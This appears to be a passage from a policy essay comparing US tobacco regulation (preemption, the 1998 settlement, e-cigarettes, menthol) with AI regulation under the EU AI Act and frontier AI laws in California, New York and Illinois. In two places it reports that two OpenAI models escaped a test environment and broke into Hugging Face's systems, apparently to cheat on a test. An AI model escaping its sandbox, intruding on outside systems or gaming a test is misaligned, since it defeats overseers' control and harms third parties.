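Maine repealed its preemptive law in 1997, and in 2002 Delaware became the first state to lift preemption of local smoking limits by legislation. The number of states that preempted local limits in government offices, private workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009, according to CDC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws*.

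States got there in several ways:

- Seven legislatures repealed preemption, and six of them did it in the same law that set new statewide limits on smoking. Illinois passed a separate repeal.
- Nevada's voters ended it by ballot in 2006.
- South Carolina's supreme court ruled in 2008 that state law had never barred local limits. Washington's court had ruled the other way in 2005.
- Montana and Rhode Island wrote an expiry date into the preemption itself.

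Montana's version is the most relevant to phase-ins. Its 2005 law exempted bars and casinos and stopped cities from banning smoking there, but both provisions expired on 1 October 2009. Bar owners got four years to prepare, and opponents of the exemption did not need a second vote to end it. But a date in the statute helps only while no majority wants to remove it, as Austria's cancelled ban showed.

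Repeal of state preemption was limited to smoking restrictions, and preemption lasted longest where no organised group was trying to pass the local rules it blocked. CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies* found that, over the ten years to the end of 2010, the number of states preempting local advertising rules stayed at 18, and the number preempting local rules on sales to minors rose from 21 to 22. It attributes this to campaigners concentrating on smoke-free laws, with few cities trying to pass the other kinds.

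Local activity increased after states repealed preemption. Chakraborty and colleagues counted two Illinois localities that passed smoke-free workplace laws under preemption and 27 that did so after repeal. In Louisiana the figures were none and 21. Repeal probably did not cause the whole increase, because states tend to repeal when public opinion is already moving. In Tennessee, repeal bills repeatedly failed in the legislature's agriculture committee, whichever party was in control, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*. Tennessee's preemption law dates from 1994 and was partially repealed in 2022, for venues that admit only adults, according to *What is preemption?* by NACCHO, the association of local health departments.

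Preemption has also returned on new subjects, such as the minimum age for buying tobacco. As states rewrote their minimum-age laws, seven added or widened preemption, bringing the total from 19 to 26 by 2022, according to *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US*.

### The 1998 settlement

Starting in 1994, states sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. The lawsuits forced the release of millions of pages of company documents, including many of those quoted above. A settlement proposed in 1997 would have confirmed the FDA's authority over tobacco, but it needed an act of Congress, and the bill died in the Senate in June 1998. That November, 46 states reached a settlement that didn't need Congress. The largest companies agreed to pay them about $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their marketing, for example by removing large billboards.

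The settlement bound only the companies that signed it. They would have to raise prices to pay for it, and they worried that small manufacturers would stay out and undercut them. The agreement therefore gave each state a strong financial reason to pass a law requiring non-signers to put a similar amount per cigarette into escrow, an account held against future claims. Small companies that signed early paid nothing unless their market share grew beyond roughly its level before the deal. The states extended the burden to small firms almost at once because the large firms had made it a condition, as predicted in Section 2 for cases where covered and exempt firms sell to the same customers. The exemption for early signers also gave them a reason to stay small, much as the 50-employee line did for firms in France.

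### The 2009 act

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996 under its existing powers over drugs and devices, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given it that authority. By then Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, had begun to support federal regulation. Its competitors opposed the bill that followed, calling it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it hard to take customers from the leading brand. The Senate passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act by 79 votes to 17, and President Obama signed it in June 2009.

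Such a late extension does not fit Callander's race well, but the industry was weaker than one would expect from its wealth. Its own documents had discredited it, far fewer Americans smoked than in the 1960s, and its largest company had come to support regulation.

The act applied immediately to cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and it let the FDA extend coverage to any other tobacco product by rule. It banned flavoured cigarettes, such as clove and strawberry, but exempted menthol cigarettes, which then had about a quarter of the market. Some health groups accepted the exemption to keep Philip Morris's support, but seven former federal health secretaries protested against it. Congress left the FDA free to ban menthol later and ordered a scientific report on the question.

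### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes were new to American shops in 2009. The FDA tried to keep them out as unapproved medical products, but in 2010 a federal appeals court told it to treat them as tobacco products unless the seller made medical claims. The agency proposed extending the act to e-cigarettes in 2014. The final rule, issued in May 2016, also covered cigars, pipe tobacco and hookah tobacco. Manufacturers with no more than 150 employees and $5 million in revenue got more time to meet some requirements but were not exempt. House members tried to change a cut-off date so that e-cigarettes already on sale would escape review, but the change never became law. An appeals court upheld the rule in 2019.

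The extension came seven years after the FDA opened its tobacco office, which fits the prediction that coverage widens once an agency has some experience. Large tobacco companies also had reasons to want it. R.J. Reynolds, which sold its own e-cigarette, urged the FDA in 2014 to ban the refillable devices that independent vape shops sold.

The rule was much harder to apply. Any product that was not on sale in February 2007 needs the FDA's permission, a requirement that covers nearly every e-cigarette. The agency postponed the application deadline, but health groups sued and a judge ordered an earlier one. In 2020 companies applied for millions of products, and the FDA refused most of them. Some makers switched to laboratory-made nicotine because the act covered only products made or derived from tobacco. Congress closed that gap in March 2022, about a year after the best-known brand switched.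 AI developers can similarly avoid a rule by dropping below its compute threshold, though lawmakers would find this harder to spot.

The FDA became more lenient during 2026. In May it authorised four flavoured e-cigarettes, two of them in flavours other than tobacco and menthol (American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress*, 2026). Later that month, Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) reported in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* that looser regulation could bring hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches to market. In July, paediatricians, health groups and parents sued over a policy that lets products be sold without the required review (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*).

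Companies were suing for looser regulation. In August a federal appeals court held that the FDA's repeated refusals of flavoured e-cigarettes amounted to a rule that it had made without public comment (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). Subsidiaries of Altria (the parent of Philip Morris in the United States) and of R.J. Reynolds then challenged the review rule, complaining that it delays their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market (Law360, *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*). The FDA said on 28 September that it would consider changing the rule (FDA, 2026). Ten years on, the act still covers e-cigarettes, but its requirements for their makers are now less strict.

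The same appeals court read another of the FDA's powers narrowly in August, deciding that the agency had probably exceeded its authority to adjust cigarette warnings when it created two new ones (Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*). The FDA's power to add products survived a court challenge partly because Congress had stated it plainly. An AI law that lets an agency "adjust" a threshold could lead to disputes over how far an adjustment may go.

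### Menthol

The FDA's scientific advisers concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes would benefit public health, because menthol makes smoke less harsh and helps young people start. The agency did not propose a ban until 2022. Indonesia, which exports clove cigarettes, complained to the World Trade Organization that the act treated its product worse than American menthols, and won in 2012. The United States could have complied by banning menthol or allowing cloves, but it did neither and settled with Indonesia in 2014.

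By 2022 menthols made up more than a third of cigarettes sold. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) cites an estimate that banning them would prevent 650,000 early deaths over four decades. It reports that the proposed ban drew about 175,000 comments in three months. Rutgers University researchers later found that 97% were form letters against the ban, that nearly half used the wording of campaigns run by Altria or Reynolds, and that only 2% were unique. Rutgers' *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* gives similar findings for nearly 250,000 comments, including those on a companion proposal on flavoured cigars.

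The FDA missed deadlines in August 2023 and March 2024. In April 2024 the Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely, citing the "immense amount of feedback". The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in 2025, and by late 2026 nothing had replaced it.

The 2024 election explains the delay of the menthol ban better than the volume of letters does. About 80% of Black smokers use menthols, President Biden needed Black voters, and a conservative group was already running television advertisements against the ban. The letters gave the administration a reason it could state in public, but their volume is a doubtful explanation on its own. A regulatory scholar told The Examination that agencies normally answer the substance of comments and ignore repetition.

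### Why one provision moved and the other did not

The FDA had the legal power to act in both cases, so delegation alone can't explain the difference. But its power over e-cigarettes was easier to use. To cover them, the agency had to show that they were tobacco products, whereas to ban menthol it had to show that the ban was appropriate for public health and consider side effects such as a black market. The White House reviews major rules of both kinds, and the president in 2016 could not run again, while the president in 2024 was seeking re-election.

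The 2016 rule also removed no products from sale on the day it took effect, and some of the biggest companies expected it to hurt small rivals more than themselves. A menthol ban would have removed a third of the cigarette market, including the two largest menthol brands, Reynolds's Newport and Altria's Marlboro Menthol, so the companies most able to fight the ban had nothing to gain from it.

Menthol also divided groups that might otherwise have supported a health measure. The NAACP, the largest civil rights organisation, backed the ban, and the African American Tobacco Control Leadership Council sued to make the FDA adopt it. Other civil rights and police organisations, some of which had taken tobacco money, warned of illicit sales and biased policing. According to The Examination, researchers found neither after Canada and the European Union banned menthol. But concern about policing in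 the United States existed independently of the industry, and evidence from Canada was unlikely to settle it.

States have gone further than the FDA, because the 2009 act left them free to restrict sales. Massachusetts stopped sales of menthol cigarettes in 2020. California's legislature passed a ban the same year, the industry forced a referendum, and voters upheld the law in 2022. Dozens of Californian cities and counties had already restricted flavoured tobacco. This is the snowball effect that Shipan and Volden would expect in a state with one of the most professional legislatures in the country.

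An agency with power over an AI rule's compute threshold might find it much easier to lower that threshold than to end an exemption for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Lowering the threshold would mostly affect newer and smaller developers, and the largest ones might welcome it, as Reynolds welcomed rules for vape shops. Ending the exemption would be more like banning menthol cigarettes, because it would take something away from thousands of firms and researchers who already use open models.

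## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and small-company relief

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a compute threshold above which AI models face stricter rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold without a new law and can apply the stricter rules to individual models below it. The act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, depend partly on company size. In July 2026 the EU amended the act, leaving the compute threshold unchanged but extending lighter treatment to companies three times as large as before and giving the Commission more power over the biggest ones.

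### Two tiers of models

The first tier covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on. The act gives no number for this tier, so the Commission supplied one in its guidelines of July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A narrow model above this threshold may not qualify, and an unusually versatile one below it may. The draft guidelines had used 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the Commission raised the threshold tenfold within a few months, without a vote in any parliament.

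The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois law.

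Neither tier has a revenue test. A start-up with 50 employees that trains a model above 10^25 operations is in the same tier as Google, whereas in Illinois it would be exempt from the safety plan and audit requirements.

Firms that adapt someone else's model mostly stay outside both tiers. Under the guidelines, such a firm becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the firm cannot find out that figure and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either threshold. The one-third threshold is also more than twice the 15% cut-off Pistillo and Villalobos proposed.

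### Who can move the lines

| Line | What depends on it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | Whether a model normally counts as general-purpose | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
| 10^25 operations | Presumption of systemic risk | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| 250 and 750 employees, with financial limits | Lighter duties, mostly for high-risk systems, and lower maximum fines | Parliament and the Council, by amending the act |

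The Commission changes the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. To block a change, opponents need a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold.

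The act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", in the wording reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that could make a change necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach a given capability with less compute. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, since it lets many more developers use 10^25 operations, including those whose models are no longer remarkable.

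The act's definitions give some support for raising the compute threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, much like the relative threshold that Kumar and Manning studied, but the compute threshold stays fixed. If the Commission leaves it unchanged, the presumption will cover more and more models that don't meet the definition.

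The act does not schedule a review specifically for the compute threshold. The Commission must evaluate the AI Office, its own department for enforcing the act, by August 2028, and report on the act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. It may change the threshold at any time before then, but does not have to.

### Designating models and disputing the label

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* sets out. The developer can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

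The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's autonomy, its number of users, and the kind of data it takes in and produces, and only one criterion concerns compute. In guidance on AI agents, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

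*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, even though its training took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The argument rests partly on the act's criteria, which mention the specific type of a model's inputs and outputs. This shows how the power to designate models might reach a dangerous specialist model, but the Commission would have trouble using it on ESM3. The Commission would first have to treat a protein model as general-purpose, although the guidelines' criterion is the ability to generate language, images or video. It would then have to show that ESM3's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and ESM3 cannot do most of what those models do.

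The Commission also designates models one at a time. This suits a single alarming release but would be a slow way to cover a class of efficient models below the compute threshold, because the Commission would have to give reasons for each designation and the developer could contest them.

### Pressure to raise the number

The Commission has found it hard to decide what to do with the threshold. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of it among the year's priorities and changes to the other criteria for systemic risk among the items that could wait, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens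 more models to cross the threshold within months. In July, Parliament and the Council made 43 numbered changes to the act, none of which changed the threshold or the duties attached to it.

Some of the pressure is to raise the threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to set it at 10^26 and review it periodically. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, that change would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028 by a little more than half.

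Raising the European threshold to 10^26 has looked riskier since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models from that year had stayed below that level. The Commission would have to separately designate each of the several models that the current threshold may well cover.

It is unclear how many developers have notified the Commission, and whether it has designated any model below the compute threshold. The act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP included a dozen developers, which roughly indicates how many to expect, though not all of them sell in Europe. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the act, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

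### Relief for companies with up to 749 employees

The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, nine months after its Omnibus on sustainability reporting. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

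The 2024 act already gave some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and either at most €50 million in turnover or at most €43 million in assets. The Omnibus extends much of it to "small mid-caps", for which each limit is three times as high (fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in assets).

Small mid-caps may now use a simplified form for the technical documentation of a high-risk system. Regulators must judge their quality-management procedures in proportion to their size. Small mid-caps also get priority in the AI Office's planned sandbox, a supervised programme for testing products before launch. For most violations, their maximum fine is now €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, while for large companies it is whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap with €150 million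 in turnover, this cuts the maximum from €15 million to €4.5 million.

The relief shrinks in steps as a company grows. Only companies with fewer than 250 employees can use a simplified way to meet parts of the quality-management requirements, an option the original act reserved for firms with fewer than ten. Small mid-caps, the next size up, get neither this option nor the lower cap on fines for banned practices. The steps are a sensible way to avoid the problem France had, where many duties began at once when a company reached 50 employees. The Omnibus gives a similar reason for the change, that companies should be able to outgrow the small-firm category without suddenly facing the rules for large ones.

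The relief makes these companies' duties less stringent but exempts none of them. Most of it concerns high-risk systems, although the lower fines also apply to breaches of the act's transparency rules, and the sandbox is open to other kinds of system. The relief does not change the duties for general-purpose models, so a small mid-cap that trains a model above 10^25 operations has the same risk duties as before.

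### Delays that outlast the deadline

The Omnibus did narrow coverage in other ways. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed making the delay depend on whether technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but the final law has fixed dates.

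The official reasons were practical. The standards for how companies should comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check them. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single point of contact. The SEC's delays for small listed companies began partly because nobody had worked out a cheap way to comply, and the EU had the same problem with companies of every size.

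The delay will exempt some systems indefinitely. The act does not apply to most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. The Omnibus clarifies that a company that sells even one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules unless its design changes significantly, although it would have been covered under the original date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

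The Omnibus also removed AI in machinery from the act's direct scope. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. A new definition of "safety component" excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency, if their failure would not endanger anyone.

The same law became stricter in one area. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban applies to companies of every size. The harm was visible and had identifiable victims, which is often not true of harm from high-risk systems. A rejected job applicant, for example, seldom knows that software made the decision.

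### More power for the AI Office

The Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot made by the model's developer. It did the same for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National authorities still supervise AI in some areas, including policing, banking and critical infrastructure.

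For these systems, the office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give it access to the system. It can make a company's promises legally binding, and fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. It can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

The same law gave relief to companies with up to 749 employees and strengthened regulatory powers over companies that are mostly far larger. The firms that got the relief will also deal mainly with national authorities, many of which were not ready in 2026. The AI Office will gain its experience with a few large developers and platforms, and section 2 suggested that this experience would transfer poorly to supervising hundreds of small ones.

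The AI Office's staff has not grown with its powers. The Omnibus requires the office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding depends on the EU's yearly budget. Soares (2026), citing a Commission official in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget, which would increase the total by about a quarter. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Even if every new recruit joined the safety team, it would have 76 people.

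### The first months of enforcement

The duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

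These powers had become more urgent in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

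The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, when asked about OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Requesting information is a much milder step than any of these.

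Larger companies have less to gain from moving the threshold than from influencing how the Commission applies the duties above it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed a voluntary code that shows how to comply. Meta did not sign, and Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. That accusation gives the Commission a reason to be careful with its first fines under the AI Act.

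### What small firms and safety groups want

Small-business groups objected mainly to the duties for high-risk systems. In *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, calls those duties disproportionate for its members. It welcomes the Omnibus for addressing several of their concerns but says that gaps remain. The complaint is partly justified, because documenting a system costs about the same for a company with 30 employees as for one with 30,000.

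Small technology companies can also want strict rules for large model developers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents such companies, criticised the Commission after the Hugging Face intrusion because "Europe's response to it has been silence". Many small firms build on models from OpenAI or Google and depend on those companies for documentation and security. The AI Office has a reporting channel for these firms. Their position is close to that of small French firms in the model of Garicano and colleagues, which gain from duties on larger companies and do not want to bear those duties themselves.

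Safety groups have not pushed for wider coverage either. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society organisations asked the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the office should concentrate its enforcement staff on the small number of developers with the most capable models. That is probably the best use of 35 people, but it leaves no organised group calling for a lower threshold.

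The case against the Omnibus is that relief for small companies tends to spread, and its own text is evidence of this. It extended one shortcut from firms with fewer than ten employees to firms with fewer than 250, and raised the cutoff for other relief from 250 employees to 750. The stated reason was that companies outgrowing one category face much the same burdens as those still inside it, and a company with 800 employees could later make the same argument. Headcount can also be a poor guide to potential harm, since a supplier with 300 employees can sell hiring software to hundreds of large employers.

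Supporters can reply that the companies must still meet the same safety requirements, and that the law forbids using the simpler procedures to lower protection. How well this works in practice depends on checks by national authorities. American small companies won their exemption from auditors' checks after larger firms had spent six years complying, so they could cite those firms' costs. The EU widened its relief before any company had complied with the high-risk duties, so neither side could cite actual costs or harms.

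## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. All three put their strictest duties on developers that have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California's legislators settled on that combination while cutting back a bill in response to industry objections, and the other two states copied it. California twice considered letting a state official change its compute threshold without a new law, as the European Commission can with its own, but neither proposal became law.

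### The bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It had no revenue test. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill's formal title, required a developer, before training began, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer also had to hire outside auditors and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Fines could reach 10% of the model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

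SB 1047 would also have let California's Government Operations Agency move the threshold. Drafts in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* required the agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation before January 2027 and every year after that.

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024, partly because of its scope. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill would have let an agency update the compute threshold each year, lowering it as algorithms improved. This only partly answers his objection, because a threshold low enough to catch a specialised model such as ESM3, at about 10^24 operations, would also catch a great many ordinary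 chatbots. Newsom was in effect objecting to compute as the measure, but his veto also left the large models without rules.

### The expert report's advice

Newsom then convened the group that wrote the 2025 California report, in which Bommasani and colleagues compared several kinds of threshold. They thought a developer's general characteristics, such as its headcount, were a poor guide, since a small company can build a very capable model and a huge company may build only trivial ones. Training compute was the most attractive measure of cost, but they advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. Thresholds based on risk tests or on a model's effects, such as its number of users, would be more closely tied to harm, but the tests are immature and nobody can count users before release.

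SB 53, Wiener's next bill, used the compute threshold. Legislators then combined it with a test of the developer's revenue, which is close to the kind of measure the experts had favored least.

### How SB 53 narrowed

In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a large developer by compute alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added a $100 million revenue test that month to avoid overburdening start-ups. It also added yearly outside audits, which would start in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

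By the last days of the session, two months later, legislators had cut most of this. They had raised the revenue test to $500 million, dropped the audits, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts in its September analysis and wrote that legislators had made them to address opponents' concerns. Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. Others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

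Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million probably relieved few developers of the full duties at the time, because hardly any company with revenue in that range had trained a model with 10^26 operations. The September rewrite also extended basic duties to smaller developers. A developer with a 10^26 model and $60 million in revenue had no duties under the July version, but under the final law it must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. A developer with $300 million in revenue went from the full duties to the basic ones.

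Another September change, which limited the models that need reports, mattered more than the revenue figure. The July bill required a large developer to publish a report on every new foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many tasks), whatever its size. The final law requires reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the July wording, a developer with one model above that threshold would also have owed reports on its new smaller models, such as the Claude models that Anthropic says it trained with less compute.

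Later amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the bill covered. The July version let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" from 2027, but only to keep the term applying to well-resourced companies at the frontier. The Attorney General could therefore have updated the definition as leading developers changed their methods. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to pose a substantial risk, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal, and covering them would have required a new law.

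California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

Supporters defend the narrow start as a way to gather evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes transparency now as the basis for later regulation, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, makes the same case at length. The Carnegie report warns that early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how California manages these risks for years. But the evidence comes almost entirely from developers above the threshold. The law encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving smaller models, so the state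 could learn a lot about covered firms and still have little evidence for deciding whether to cover others.

### The advice due by January 2027

In place of the Attorney General's power, the law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more regulation, criticised this as a lack of "updateability" in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that wants less regulation, praised the law's limited scope in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, but it too saw a need for updates, saying the law's value depends on whether California keeps updating the definition of "frontier".

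*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the department to consider how early a developer can know that the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether an outsider can check the answer. The department must also align with any federal definition where that serves the law's purposes, so a federal threshold could lead California to raise or lower its own.

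The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The State of California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still listed no report in August. The comment period closed a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about training compute, so the submissions cannot address either event.

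The department must also keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier of AI development. As with the EU's definition, this can justify lowering the compute threshold when capable models need less compute, or raising it when ordinary models exceed it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, regardless of their revenue. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

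Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, a common bargain in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act as following the same template as California's, with the $500 million revenue test and fines of $1 million and $3 million. A start-up that spends $200 million on compute and earns $50 million was a large developer under the original bill and is not one now. (A law firm's comparison, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still lists a separate test of $100 million in compute cost for New York, perhaps a remnant of the first version. At current prices it would make little difference.)

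Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to such laws. The location of the leading developers helps explain the margins. They have their headquarters in other states, so Illinois legislators could vote for strict duties without burdening many local employers. Legislators would find it harder to vote for a lower threshold that covered Chicago start-ups.

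| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audit from 2028 |
| Strictest duties apply above | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
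| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protections, but otherwise each state required at least as much of developers as the one before. New York and Illinois also kept California's coverage thresholds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the three laws amount to a national standard in practice. That makes the shared thresholds convenient for developers and awkward for any one state to change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

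California and Illinois also bar their cities from making their own rules on frontier models, so such rules cannot start in cities there and spread to the state level, as smoking rules did.

### Offices, reports and fees

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports through the state's cybersecurity centre. Large developers must also send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois gave the job to its emergency management agency. Its Attorney General receives the same reports and brings any cases.

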